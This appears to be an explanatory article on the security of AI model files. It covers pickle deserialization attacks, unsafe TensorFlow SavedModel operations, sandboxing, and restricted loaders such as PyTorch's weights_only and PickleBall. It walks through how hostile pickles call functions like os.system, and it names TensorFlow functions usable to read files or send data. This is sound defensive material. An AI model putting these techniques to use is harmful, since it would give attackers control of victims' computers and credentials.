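# Securing AI model files: untrusted code execution, file formats and memory-safe loaders

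## What a model file contains and how it can harm the computer that reads it

Model file security addresses the risk that loading an AI model downloaded from a stranger gives that stranger control of the computer. A stored model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, called weights, set during training. Training is expensive, so developers publish finished models for others to reuse. To publish a model, a developer first saves it to files through serialisation, which turns objects in a program's memory into bytes that a disk can store. The developer then uploads the files to a hub, a service that hosts models for download. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues surveyed the field in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). To use a downloaded model, a user runs library code called a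 loader, which rebuilds the objects from the bytes in a process called deserialisation.

Deserialising files written by an attacker can make the loader run commands the attacker chose, with all the rights of the program that loaded the model. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution. On a developer's laptop, those rights usually extend to private documents, access keys and the company network. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found hostile models on Hugging Face containing code that profiles the machine, steals credentials, or opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker runs commands remotely.

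### What a user downloads

A hub publishes each model as a folder, called the model repository, and different programs read different parts of it. The largest files hold the weights, which often take up many gigabytes. A loader, such as the `torch.load` function in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, turns the weights into arrays in memory. The weights are useless without an architecture, which describes the model's layers and how numbers pass between them. Some weight files include the architecture. More often, a library on the user's machine defines it, and a small configuration file, usually in the plain-text format JSON, supplies its name and dimensions.

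Language models also need tokenizer files and a chat template. The tokenizer files hold the vocabulary that a tokenizer library uses to split text into the units the model processes. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the model's input text, and a template engine runs it whenever the user sends a message. Some repositories also include Python files, typically because the architecture is too new to be in the standard libraries, and the Python interpreter reads and runs these files directly.

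Loading one model can run several parsers, which are the code that interprets a file's bytes. For example, a PyTorch weight file is commonly a ZIP archive containing a stream in Python's pickle format. A file's name is a poor guide to which parsers will read it. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 1,266 files whose extensions suggested pickle but for which Hugging Face offered no scan result. They found pickle in 685 of them and none in 580, and could not open the last one.

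### Two kinds of failure

A hostile file can take over the machine if its format allows it to run code. The loader is then working as designed, and the problem is using such a format for files from untrusted sources. Python's *pickle* is the standard example, and its maintainers warn at the top of its documentation: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust."

A model file can also cause harm by exploiting a memory bug in the parser, even if its format allows only numbers and text, not instructions. A parser that uses a length from the file without checking it may read or write outside the intended memory. An attacker can sometimes use such memory corruption to execute code.

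Anyone choosing a defence has to distinguish memory bugs from code execution that a format allows by design. A memory bug is a mistake, and once it is reported, it receives a CVE (the public identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability), the developers release a corrected version, and harmless files load as before. Execution by design can't be fixed this way, because harmless files rely on the same instructions. It is also much easier to exploit. A pickle that calls a standard Python function will run on nearly any machine with Python, whereas an attack on a memory bug usually has to fit a particular version of the parser and get past the operating system's own protections.

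Some flaws fall between execution by design and memory corruption. A format may hold only data while its loader treats part of that data as the name of a Python function to import. Digregorio and colleagues found this in Keras, a library for building neural networks. They wrote a JSON configuration that named a command-running function where Keras expected a layer, and Keras imported the function and called it. The effect resembled execution by design and involved no memory corruption, but the Keras developers had not intended it, and they restricted such imports in version 3.9.

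### The pickle machine

Pickle comes with Python, and its files are small programs. The comments in its source code describe a virtual machine that reads a sequence of opcodes, one-byte instructions that sometimes carry an argument such as a number or a piece of text. The machine keeps objects on a stack and in a memo. Most opcodes put an object on top of the stack or take objects off it. The memo is a numbered store for objects that are used again later in the file, so a list that occurs twice in a model is loaded as one shared list instead of two copies. The machine executes each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP.

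This language has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. The comments also list function calls as missing, which is true only in the sense that the machine cannot define a function and jump to it. The language can still be dangerous because the machine can fetch a function that already exists on the computer and call it. Python programmers use the word "callable" for any function or class that a program can call.

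The following 25 bytes, counting the line breaks, are a complete and harmless pickle:

```
cbuiltins
len
(S'abc'
tR.
```

They use `len`, Python's function for measuring length. The loader goes through them as follows.

| Bytes | Opcode | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `builtins` and `len` | GLOBAL | Imports the module `builtins`, finds `len` in it and pushes the function | `len` |
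| `(` | MARK | Pushes a marker | `len`, marker |
| `S'abc'` | STRING | Pushes the text | `len`, marker, `'abc'` |
| `t` | TUPLE | Packs everything above the marker into a tuple (a fixed list) and removes the marker | `len`, `('abc',)` |
| `R` | REDUCE | Takes off the tuple and the callable, calls one with the other and pushes the result | `3` |
| `.` | STOP | Takes off the top object and returns it | empty |

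The user gets the number 3. That number occurs nowhere in the file; the loader obtained it by running a function.

The same six steps work with callables other than `len`. GLOBAL needs only a module name and an object name, and by default Python imports whatever they point to. REDUCE then calls whatever callable it finds under the tuple, without checking that the callable builds an object, let alone one that belongs in a model. Python's documentation shows a stream with the same six opcodes that calls `os.system`, which passes text to the operating system's command shell. The text in that example makes the shell print "hello world", and an attacker would only have to change the text to make the file hostile.

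Later versions of pickle also have STACK_GLOBAL, which takes the module and object names from the stack instead of from the bytes that follow the opcode. The import works the same way, but the names may appear much earlier in the stream, so anyone inspecting the file has to trace them back.

A pickle of plain data needs no imports or calls. The documentation of Python's *pickletools*, a module that lists a stream's opcodes without executing them, gives the pair (1, 2) as an example. Its pickle consists of a version number, two opcodes that push integers, one that makes a tuple of them, one that stores the tuple in the memo, and STOP.

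### Why pickle calls functions at all

Pickle has opcodes for Python's basic types, such as numbers, text and lists, but not for the classes that library authors write. A class can define a special method, `__reduce__`, that specifies how to rebuild its objects. When Python saves an object, it calls this method, which normally returns a callable and a tuple of arguments, sometimes with further state to restore afterwards. Python writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file, along with any further state. When the file is loaded, the REDUCE opcode calls the callable with those arguments to create the object, and any further state is then restored.

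Kellas and colleagues illustrate a legitimate use of `__reduce__` with a class for tensors, the arrays that hold a model's weights. The class's `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file, along with the file's name. Loading the model runs that function and produces the tensor. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` returns some other callable and create the hostile file with Python's ordinary save function. The method runs only on the attacker's machine, and the victim receives the resulting opcodes.

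Pickle stores functions by name, so the file does not contain the code for the functions it calls. An attacker can still do harm by naming functions in the standard library, which every machine that runs Python has. These include functions that start other programs, open network connections and execute text as Python code.

Other opcodes can also do damage. Qin and colleagues sort the sensitive ones into imports, calls and alterations. Several opcodes besides REDUCE make calls. NEWOBJ creates an instance of a class, and the older INST imports the class and creates the instance in one step. BUILD restores an object's saved state by calling the object's `__setstate__` method if it has one, and otherwise by copying the saved values into the object's attributes. An attacker can use BUILD to replace one of the model's methods, so that the payload executes only when the user first runs the model.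 Kellas and colleagues include this delayed attack among those a defence must stop.

SETITEM stores a value under a key in a dictionary, Python's table of keys and values. This is harmless when the dictionary belongs to the model, but GLOBAL can also fetch a dictionary that belongs to Python itself, and SETITEM then changes the running program. Qin and colleagues devised such an attack on the registry that Python uses to match code numbers to callables. The stream first edits the registry and then imports a callable by its number, so no import opcode contains the callable's name.

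### Why a stream acts before its end

The loader executes each opcode as it reads it. If the tenth opcode is REDUCE, the function call it makes finishes before the loader interprets the eleventh. STOP only returns the finished object. In the version of the loader written in Python, it does this by raising an internal exception that carries the object out of the reading loop.

A program that loads a file and then checks whether the result is a model checks too late, because a hostile call in the file runs during loading. If an invalid opcode follows the call, loading fails, but the command has already run. Loading can also succeed after a hostile call, since the stream can discard the call's return value with the opcode POP and go on to rebuild a working model.

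*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) gives an example of such tampering. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, saved it with pickle and inserted a call to `os.system` into the saved file. Their command only lists the files in the current folder. The altered file's opcodes differ from the original's by an import, an argument and a REDUCE. In a real model, these would lie among many legitimate instructions of the same kind.

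Up to version 2.2, Python's REDUCE refused to call a function unless a programmer had registered it as a safe constructor or marked it with a special attribute. Version 2.3, released in 2003, dropped this check. The comments in Android's copy of the source describe the change as "the abandonment of any pretense" that pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. The reasons given are that nobody had done a sufficient security analysis and that no use case justified the effort of one. The second reason is harder to defend now that people routinely download pickled models from strangers.

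### Why PyTorch adopted it

Kellas and colleagues attribute pickle's spread to its convenience. It comes with Python, the main language of machine learning, and can save almost any object in a line or two of code. PyTorch built its save function on pickle, so its users adopted the format too. Casey and colleagues note that besides weights, a PyTorch file can hold the model's architecture, the current state of training and callbacks, which are functions that run at set points during training. Pickle is convenient and carries hardly any risk when researchers reload their own work, but it became risky when people began sharing files.

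Estimates of how many shared models still use pickle depend on which models are counted. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues applied nearly the same download threshold to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 out of 10,023, or 9.3%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of every age and went by file extension, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones and tested the doubtful files. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that new publishers are moving away from pickle. The older repositories remain online, and some of the new ones are widely used. The most popular pickle model in the 2026 count had 7.2 million downloads a month.

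### Classifying the formats

Digregorio and colleagues classify model formats in two ways. The first is by how they represent the model. Code-based formats, such as pickle, serialise the model's code objects directly, while data-based formats describe its structure in declarations, for instance in JSON. The second is by how much of the model they store. A self-contained format includes everything a loader needs to restore the model with a single call. Other formats store only part of the model, usually the weights, and the user has to supply the code that defines the architecture.

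Their survey covers what the documentation of five popular frameworks recommends, so it omits safetensors and GGUF, which publishers now use widely for language models. Qin and colleagues class both as data-based. The table's self-containment entries for these two formats are based on Digregorio and colleagues' definition and the contents of the files.

| Format | Code-based or data-based | Self-contained | What the file holds |
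|---|---|---|---|
| pickle | Code-based | Yes, provided that the user has any custom classes it refers to; many pickles hold weights only | A stream of opcodes |
| .keras | Data-based, except that Lambda layers can carry Python bytecode | Yes | A ZIP archive with a JSON description of the model and its weights |
| SavedModel (TensorFlow) | Data-based | Yes | A graph of operations, the weights and optional extra files |
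| ONNX | Data-based | Yes | A graph built from a limited set of operators, and its parameters |
| safetensors | Data-based | No | Weights, with a short header |
| GGUF | Data-based | Yes, for architectures that the loading program already implements | Weights, settings and usually the tokenizer |

Pickle can restore a whole model because it can call any code that the model needs. Safetensors contains nothing to call because it leaves out the architecture, which the user must then get from somewhere else. If the architecture comes as Python code from an unverified source, running that code brings back the same danger. Digregorio and colleagues say that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem". That seems a little harsh for common architectures, because their code comes from a large library that many people use and inspect, which is safer to rely on than a stranger's upload. The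 criticism does hold for new or unusual architectures.

A file in a "data-based" format can still be unsafe. SavedModel is data-based, but Digregorio and colleagues list it as allowing arbitrary code execution by design, and TensorFlow's own developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models. Its graph is a kind of program, and researchers have used TensorFlow operations to access files and the network while a model runs. The .keras format is data-based unless the model includes a Lambda layer, which wraps an arbitrary Python function. Keras's `safe_mode` setting, which is on by default, is meant to block these layers.

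Researchers disagree about whether ONNX is safe. Casey and colleagues classify it as unsafe, whereas Digregorio and colleagues think arbitrary code execution is unlikely because an ONNX graph can use only predefined operators unless the user adds external libraries. In the attack that Casey and colleagues describe, the attacker puts a command in the file's metadata, the descriptive notes that accompany the model. The command runs only if the attacker tricks the victim into executing the metadata or supplies a script that does so. Running an attacker's script would compromise the victim's computer whatever the model format, so this is a much weaker objection to ONNX than the one against pickle.

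### The attacker and the victim

That judgement rests on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and what the victim does. The attacker is a stranger who writes or alters a model file and publishes it on a hub, perhaps under a name that resembles a respected one, or sends it directly to the victim. The victim loads it with the usual function of a genuine library. Digregorio and colleagues add that the attacker has no prior access to the victim's computer and no influence over its settings or the options the victim passes to the loader. The victim's safety therefore depends largely on the library's default options. The attacker's goal is to run arbitrary code on the victim's computer, during loading or soon after.

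Casey and colleagues also consider that an attacker could alter an honest publisher's file on its way to the user. Digregorio and colleagues cite a monitoring study that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months.

Backdoors in the weights fall outside this threat model. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then gives the answer its maker trained into it. Such a model can do real damage through its outputs, but its files may be flawless. Kellas and colleagues therefore exclude backdoors and leave them to other defences.

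Defenders disagree about where the protection belongs, and most of their proposals fall into six groups. Some defenders treat a model as a program and would run it in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system calls it can reach. Some would keep pickle but have the loader refuse any callable that isn't on an allowlist. Others would scan files before anyone loads them, and others want publishers to switch to formats that hold only data. Some would rewrite the parsers in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which by default prevents out-of-bounds access, and some would have users verify who published a file before they open it.

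## The view that a model is a program and belongs in a sandbox

Developers of machine learning frameworks are among the strongest supporters of sandboxing. The developers of TensorFlow, which Google created, write in their security policy that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". They advise anyone who has to run an untrusted model to do so in a sandbox.

On this view, a hostile file can start running commands in several ways, and a defence against one leaves the others open. A sandbox should prevent the attacker's commands from reading private documents, stealing keys or sending anything over the network, however those commands start.

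### What the frameworks count as a vulnerability

Under TensorFlow's security policy, the developers recognise a vulnerability only if it arises in a use they have described as safe, and loading an untrusted model is not one. If a model copies the user's files to a stranger, they therefore do not count that as a vulnerability in TensorFlow. Even memory corruption in a TensorFlow operation counts only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-quality model, and the developers ask for a demonstration on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. They take more responsibility for hostile inputs to a trusted model, but only in eight formats, including PNG, WAV and CSV. Users should sandbox the processing of anything else, such as video.

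TensorFlow's checkpoints hold only the values of a model's variables, and their risk depends on the user's code. If that code builds a file path from text in the checkpoint, an attacker who edits the text can choose which file the program opens.

PyTorch's developers took much the same position in the policy they shipped with version 2.6. They wrote that "Pytorch models are programs" and said they do not consider any of the topics in their guidance on secure use, which include running untrusted models, to be vulnerabilities.

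The *Security Policy* of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models stored as GGUF files, is harder to interpret. Its maintainers list the source folders for which they accept reports. The list covers the core library, the code that reads GGUF files and most of the server, but not the server's web interface, its experimental features or bugs that only make it crash or hang. The maintainers also tell users always to run untrusted models in a container or a virtual machine, and they add that nothing covered by this advice counts as a vulnerability. It is therefore unclear whether they would accept a report about a hostile GGUF file that overflows a buffer in a listed folder's code when the user runs the model outside a sandbox.

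These exclusions make CVE counts a poor measure of how safely a framework handles malicious models, since developers who regard an attack as expected behaviour have no reason to request a CVE for it. Google's security team has likewise stopped treating Keras's `safe_mode` as a security boundary.

### SavedModel, a graph that can open files

TensorFlow's SavedModel format is the clearest case of a model that is a program. It stores the model's weights along with a computation graph, in which each node is an operation with its fixed arguments and the connections carry tensors from one operation to the next. TensorFlow executes this graph whenever a user requests a prediction from the loaded model.

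Most operations do arithmetic, but some read and write files or contact other computers, because training on large datasets and across many machines requires it. In an earlier version of the policy, TensorFlow's developers warned that a graph may use the disk and the network and even start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process.

A malicious pickle usually does its damage during loading, whereas a malicious SavedModel may do no harm until inference, when the model makes predictions. For example, a graph that doubles a number could also read a text file from the disk before returning the result. The user would get the correct answer and notice nothing. Loading a SavedModel without incident is therefore little evidence that it is safe. A single trial prediction doesn't show much more, since a graph can behave differently for different inputs.

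Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, investigated how much an attacker could do with TensorFlow's ordinary functions. They developed a technique for finding persistent functions, which TensorFlow stores in the saved model and so carries to the victim's machine, and had large language models analyse what each function could do. They found 1,083 persistent functions in TensorFlow 2.15 and sorted them by five main capabilities, including file access and network messaging. From 20 of these functions they made five building blocks, which they combined into four attacks. One leaked files, one exposed the victim's IP address, one ran arbitrary code and one gave the attacker a shell. None of the attacks was detected by the scanners they tried, which were those of Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub and the open-source tool ModelScan.

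The total of 1,083 shows how much material an attacker has to search through, not how many functions are dangerous. The 20 that the researchers used are better evidence, and they are enough to show that the format permits real attacks without any pickle or memory bug.

Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, repeated the search on TensorFlow 2.18 with a language model that could read the source code and documentation and search the web. They looked for functions that access files or the network while doing something else, since a scanner can easily flag an operation called `WriteFile`. They checked the model's findings by hand because it sometimes wrote example code that did not work. The table lists some of the functions they confirmed.

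| Function | Ordinary purpose | What a hostile model gains |
|---|---|---|
| `FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2` | Builds a dataset from a file | Reads files |
| `InitializeTableFromTextFile` | Fills a lookup table from a text file | Reads files |
| `SaveSlices` | Saves tensors | Writes files |
| `PrintV2` | Prints values for the developer | Appends text to files |
| `rpc_client` and `rpc_call` | Exchange data with another machine | Receive and send data |
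| `DebugIdentity` | Copies a tensor to a debugging tool | Sends data |

An attacker who can write files can often run code too, by changing a file that the computer runs automatically, for example when the user opens a terminal. *PAIT TF 301*, an entry in the model threat catalogue of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists this route and adds that the extra operations need not affect the model's performance.

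TensorFlow's developers could not simply remove the functions, because benign models and standard workflows depend on them, as Ali and Case (2026) point out in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*.

### How isolation works

A program has to make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to use the disk or the network card. Each layer of isolation either limits what the kernel lets the program do or puts something between the program and the kernel.

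The simplest layer is a separate, unprivileged user account that owns nothing of value. The kernel checks the account against the permissions on each file, so a model running there can't open the researcher's private documents. A container gives the process its own view of the machine, with a separate file system, process list and network interface. Files outside the container don't appear in that view, but the container still uses the host's kernel, which is a reason for caution about relying on containers alone. PyTorch's developers warn users of TorchServe, their server for running models, that putting it in a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted model archive.

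A system-call filter makes the kernel refuse certain requests. On Linux, the usual mechanism is seccomp, which checks each call's number and raw arguments. It can stop a process from starting other programs, for instance. It can't distinguish between file names, because the argument is only the memory address where the name is stored. A filter that lets the framework open its weights therefore also lets the model open any other file the process can access. For this reason, tools such as nsjail, which TensorFlow's earlier policy recommended, combine filters with a restricted view of the file system.

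A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that does a kernel's work. Google's gVisor, the best-known example, intercepts the model's system calls and handles them itself, making only a limited set of calls to the host. To break out, an attacker has to defeat gVisor and then the host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware, and a program called the hypervisor isolates it from the host. Both are slower than a plain container for some workloads.

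The remaining measures limit what the model can access. Removing the network connection stops a reverse shell from connecting to the attacker, but the user then has to download the model beforehand, because many loaders fetch missing files as they run. If the sandbox contains no credentials, such as passwords and access keys, an attacker gains little by stealing its settings. Read-only storage stops the model from altering files that the computer will later run.

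| Layer | What a hostile model can still reach |
|---|---|
| Unprivileged account | Files open to every account, the network, and the host's whole kernel |
| Container | Any folder or device the user has shared with it, the network unless the user cuts it off, and the host's kernel |
| System-call filter | Anything the permitted calls can do, and bugs in the kernel code behind those calls |
| User-space kernel | Shared files and connections, and any flaw in the user-space kernel itself |
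| Virtual machine | Shared folders, the network, flaws in the simulated devices, and leaks through the shared processor |
| No network | Local files, and whoever receives the model's output |
| No credentials | Services that ask for no password, and the data the user gives the model |
| Read-only storage | Everything it can read, and the network |

The files and network access available inside a sandbox often matter more than the strength of its isolation. The file-leak attack that Zhu and colleagues built needs a file worth stealing and a way to send it out. A virtual machine that holds the researcher's cloud keys and has open internet access supplies both. A plain container with neither would defeat the attack, even though it isolates programs less strongly than a virtual machine. Rented cloud machines need extra care because many providers run an internal service that gives temporary keys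 to any program on the machine that requests them.

### Where sandboxes fall short

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which weakens several of these layers. The GPU's driver runs partly in the host's kernel, and a container that uses the GPU must communicate directly with that driver. gVisor also passes GPU requests to the host's driver, so a flaw in the driver could let a model bypass the extra kernel. Giving a virtual machine its own GPU and running the driver inside it is safer but ties up expensive hardware. Sharing a GPU adds other risks. TensorFlow's developers cite research on side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing, that might expose data from other models on the same GPU. They add that hardware bugs might let an attacker leave malicious code running there. The hostile models that researchers have found on hubs do simpler things, such as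 opening reverse shells, so these risks matter most to companies that run many customers' models on shared hardware.

Such companies also can't run all their models in a single sandbox, because it would protect the host but not the customers from each other. TensorFlow's ModelServer, for example, can run the graphs of several SavedModels in one service, and anyone who supplies a graph can execute code there. TensorFlow's developers leave isolating the models from each other to whoever runs the service, and do not treat a lack of isolation as a vulnerability.

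A model in service must also receive its users' data, so a sandbox cannot keep that data from it. The operator can block outgoing connections, but the model must still return answers. A hostile model could store one person's question and hide it in another person's answer. Starting a fresh sandbox for each user would prevent this, but the operator would have to load the weights each time. The program that receives the answers is also at risk. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* assumes that whoever controls any input to a model controls all of its output. It recommends either parsing the output in a sandboxed process or restricting it to simple types such as an array of numbers. These precautions seem even more necessary if the attacker wrote the model.

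Researchers pose a different problem because they often load models in notebooks, interactive documents that run code piece by piece in one long-lived process. That process commonly holds private datasets, a token for the hub and keys to the company's cloud account, and code in a model loaded there can access all of them. Kaggle, which hosts both models and notebooks, relies mainly on the isolation of its cloud notebooks, according to Digregorio and colleagues. That isolation separates the notebook from the researcher's laptop, but it can't protect keys that the researcher pastes into the notebook, and it no longer applies once the researcher downloads the model.

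Security practitioners therefore put much of their effort into securing the systems around the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported in July 2026 on flaws that let model repositories run code despite a check designed to stop it. Jeremy Powell, head of information security at the log-management company Sumo Logic, said the defences that matter now are controlling outgoing connections, segmenting the network and handling credentials carefully. All three limit the damage after an attacker's code has started running.

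The most serious objection is that many users will never build a sandbox. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models and showed them a short PyTorch script that loads a pickle without restrictions. Only 28 named arbitrary code execution as a concern. The sample is small, and the question measured concern rather than practice, but someone who sees no danger in loading a file is unlikely to set up a virtual machine for it. Although framework developers can reasonably say that no setting makes a stranger's program safe, a project that tells users to isolate models, but whose ordinary loading function doesn't isolate them, leaves the hardest work to users who are poorly prepared to do it.

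### Containing an attack without recognising it

Supporters of sandboxing reply that the alternatives require someone to know what an attack looks like. TensorFlow's developers recommend a sandbox for shared models because, they say, there are "no good ways to detect malicious models/graphs/checkpoints", and llama.cpp's maintainers give the same reason. Ali and Case describe a model on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell and went undetected for three days. It had 108 downloads by the time they found it. A sandbox without network access would have blocked that connection on the first day, without anyone having to recognize the payload.

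Restricted loaders and data-only formats also have this property, contrary to the claim that only isolation does. A restricted loader can refuse a callable that nobody has yet used in an attack, and a data-only format removes the instructions that make calls. But each closes one route, while a sandbox also limits attacks that arrive through a parser bug or through Python code in the repository. A sandbox gives the broadest protection against unforeseen attacks, provided that malicious code can't escape it and the user has put nothing valuable inside.

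Some researchers also run models in a sandbox to look for suspicious system calls, which again requires them to tell malicious behavior from harmless behavior. Ali and Case note that a single call to `torch.load` can produce thousands of system calls, many of them from PyTorch itself or from the start-up of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on GPUs. The record alone does not show which calls the model caused. By their account, 84% of the models that Casey and colleagues flagged for suspicious calls during loading were false alarms. Ali and Case's own tool separates the model's calls from the background by tagging the thread that loads or runs the model, along with any thread or process it starts.

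In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) define what a model may do instead of what an attack looks like. They divide a model's use into loading, inference and training, draw up an allowlist of interactions with the host for each phase, and treat anything else as a violation. They tested the method on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 334 from an earlier dataset and 31 demonstration attacks. It detected all the attacks, including four based on the work of Zhu and colleagues, with a false-alarm rate close to zero. This strongly supports the idea that benign models behave predictably, though attackers have not yet had time to adapt to the method.

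A clean test run doesn't justify moving the model out of the sandbox. Ali and Case feed each model artificial input of a suitable type, and they acknowledge that their tool misses payloads that stay dormant during the analysis. An attacker can write a payload that runs only on a particular word or date, so the isolation has to stay in place while the model is in real use.

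## The view that pickle can stay if the loader is restricted

A restricted loader is much easier for the user than a sandbox. It reads pickle files but lets them use only the callables on an allowlist, and it stops with an error if a file names anything else. The user doesn't have to build a virtual machine or know what an attack looks like, and publishers don't have to convert their files. Supporters of this view accept that pickle is dangerous because it can call any function. They argue that a model needs only a few functions, mostly ones that rebuild tensors, so a loader can refuse the rest with little inconvenience.

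Many people still depend on pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with pickle-only models get more than 400 million downloads a month. These repositories include 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, and Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel together published over 500 of them. Converting a model to safetensors doesn't always remove the pickle, because publishers often leave the old file next to the new one. People who fine-tune a recent language model (train it further on their own data) sometimes add a new pickle file that records the training settings.

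### PyTorch's `weights_only` setting

The main restricted loader for pickle is PyTorch's, which a user turns on by calling `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch then reads the file with its own version of the pickle machine. Python's standard machine imports whatever the GLOBAL opcode names, but PyTorch's version first looks the name up in a list and stops if it is missing. It checks again before it calls anything. The 25-byte pickle that measures the length of a text would fail at its first opcode because `len` is not on the list, and a file that names `os.system` would fail at the same point. Keras's `safe_mode` and skops, a library for storing scikit-learn models, also refuse risky content at loading time.

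PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, the code change that introduced the setting, started with a short list of allowed types: Python's basic types, such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries, and PyTorch's own classes for tensors and their storage. These are enough for a state dict, a dictionary that pairs the name of each weight tensor with its values. A state dict leaves out the model's architecture, so PyTorch's restricted loader, like a weights-only format, gets much of its safety from not restoring whole models.

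Other files are harder to load, as mikaylagawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*, warned PyTorch's users before the restriction became the default. A file that contains a whole saved model fails, and the PyTorch developer's advice for such files is to turn the restriction off. Files with other extra objects, such as arrays from the numerical library NumPy, load once the user has added the missing classes to the allowlist. For example, many training scripts keep their command-line options in a `Namespace` object from Python's `argparse` module and save it along with the weights. A user can allow that class for a single load:

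```
import argparse
import torch

with torch.serialization.safe_globals([argparse.Namespace]):
    checkpoint = torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)
```

The permission ends after the indented line.

When the loader refuses a file, its error message names the missing callable and usually includes instructions for allowing it. Users have to judge for themselves whether allowing it is safe, as Kellas and colleagues point out. Someone who copies each name from the error message into the allowlist until the file loads has removed the protection, which setting `weights_only=False` would have done in one step.

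### From option to default

PyTorch (2022) released version 1.13, the first with the setting, on 28 October 2022. The restriction was off by default, but an environment variable could force it on for a whole program. The developers of Haystack, a framework for building search and question-answering software, planned to set that variable whenever Haystack loaded a model. A contributor who tried it hit an apparent bug in PyTorch and postponed the work until version 1.13.1.

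For more than two years, anyone who had not heard of the setting got the unrestricted loader. PyTorch began warning users in version 2.4 that the default would change, and changed it in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, perhaps because it was already in PyTorch's nightly test builds.

To show why the old default was unsafe, the developer mikaylagawarecki cited a report that an intern at ByteDance had attacked training runs on a large cluster, partly by planting exploits in model checkpoints. If the report is right, malicious pickles can come from a colleague as well as from a stranger on a hub. The developer said only that the new default should "incrementally improve the safety" of `torch.load`. In PyTorch 2.13 and later, `torch.load` can also read safetensors files directly, so users can switch formats without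 changing the call.

### The cost of a fixed list

Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's default allowlist would block popular models. They took the 1,500 most downloaded of the 4,553 pickle-only repositories in their survey and traced which callables each pickle names, without executing it. Downloading or tracing failed for 74 repositories. Of the remaining 1,426 repositories, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the allowlist would block. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in the last month of the study.

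A repository counts towards the 15.4% even if only one of its files fails, so the share of individual files may be lower. Just 36 callables caused the refusals, and many of them are in well-known libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. PyTorch's developers could considerably reduce the number of refused models by permitting the most common of these callables, but someone would have to check what an attacker could do with each one.

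Library developers can more quickly solve the problem by switching the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues cite flair, a text analysis library. One of its models, which finds names of people and places in English text, has over a million downloads. Flair's models use callables outside PyTorch's list, so flair's loading function disables `weights_only`. A user who calls that function never sees the setting and gets no protection from PyTorch's safer default. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious, but the user must decide whether to trust the model. Kellas and colleagues confirmed that it was harmless by manually checking its operations against flair's source code, but few users would do this for every download.

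timm (PyTorch Image Models), a popular library of image models, had a similar gap. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes the flaw, ZDI-26-523, which let a malicious checkpoint run code on the machine of anyone who opened it. A researcher reported it in February 2026, and the advisory came out on 30 July. The advisory attributes the flaw in general terms to missing validation and links to the fix. That fix, released in March 2026 as version 1.0.26, made `weights_only=True` the default in all of timm's loading functions.

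Timm's flaw therefore appears to have been like flair's choice, in that the library's own functions did not enforce the restriction, but the reasons differ. Flair's developers had models that would not load under the fixed list. Timm's developers switched to restricted loading by adding one exception, for the class from `argparse`, which suggests that most of their checkpoints would already have loaded under the restriction.

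*Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*, a 2026 change to onnxruntime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models, restricts the last two places where the code used `torch.load`. On PyTorch versions too old to have the `weights_only` setting, the new code falls back to the ordinary loader, so outdated installations still get no protection.

### PickleBall: deriving the list from a library's code

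Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to give each library an allowlist that fits its models. They observe that a benign pickle imports and calls things only to rebuild the model and the objects inside it. The program that trained and saved the model would show exactly which objects those are, but publishers don't normally release it. The library's source code is available, however, and its definition of the model's class describes most of the model's attributes (the named values an object holds).

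PickleBall analyses this source code without running it, before the user loads the untrusted file. It produces a policy with two lists. Allowed imports are the callables that the file may fetch, and allowed invocations are those among them that it may also call with REDUCE. PickleBall keeps a queue of classes to examine, starting with the model's own class, and treats each class in one of two ways:

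- If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the callable that the method returns to both lists. It then queues the types of the callable's arguments and of any saved state.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall adds the class itself to the allowed imports only. It then queues the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes.

No class enters the queue twice, so the analysis always ends. The small library that Kellas and colleagues use to explain `__reduce__` can serve as an example. Its `Model` class has one attribute, a `Tensor`, which the function `read_weights_to_tensor` rebuilds from a file.

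| Class examined | Has `__reduce__`? | Added to allowed imports | Added to allowed invocations | Queued next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Model` | No | `Model` | Nothing | `Tensor` |
| `Tensor` | Yes | `read_weights_to_tensor` | `read_weights_to_tensor` | The type of the file name, which is plain text |

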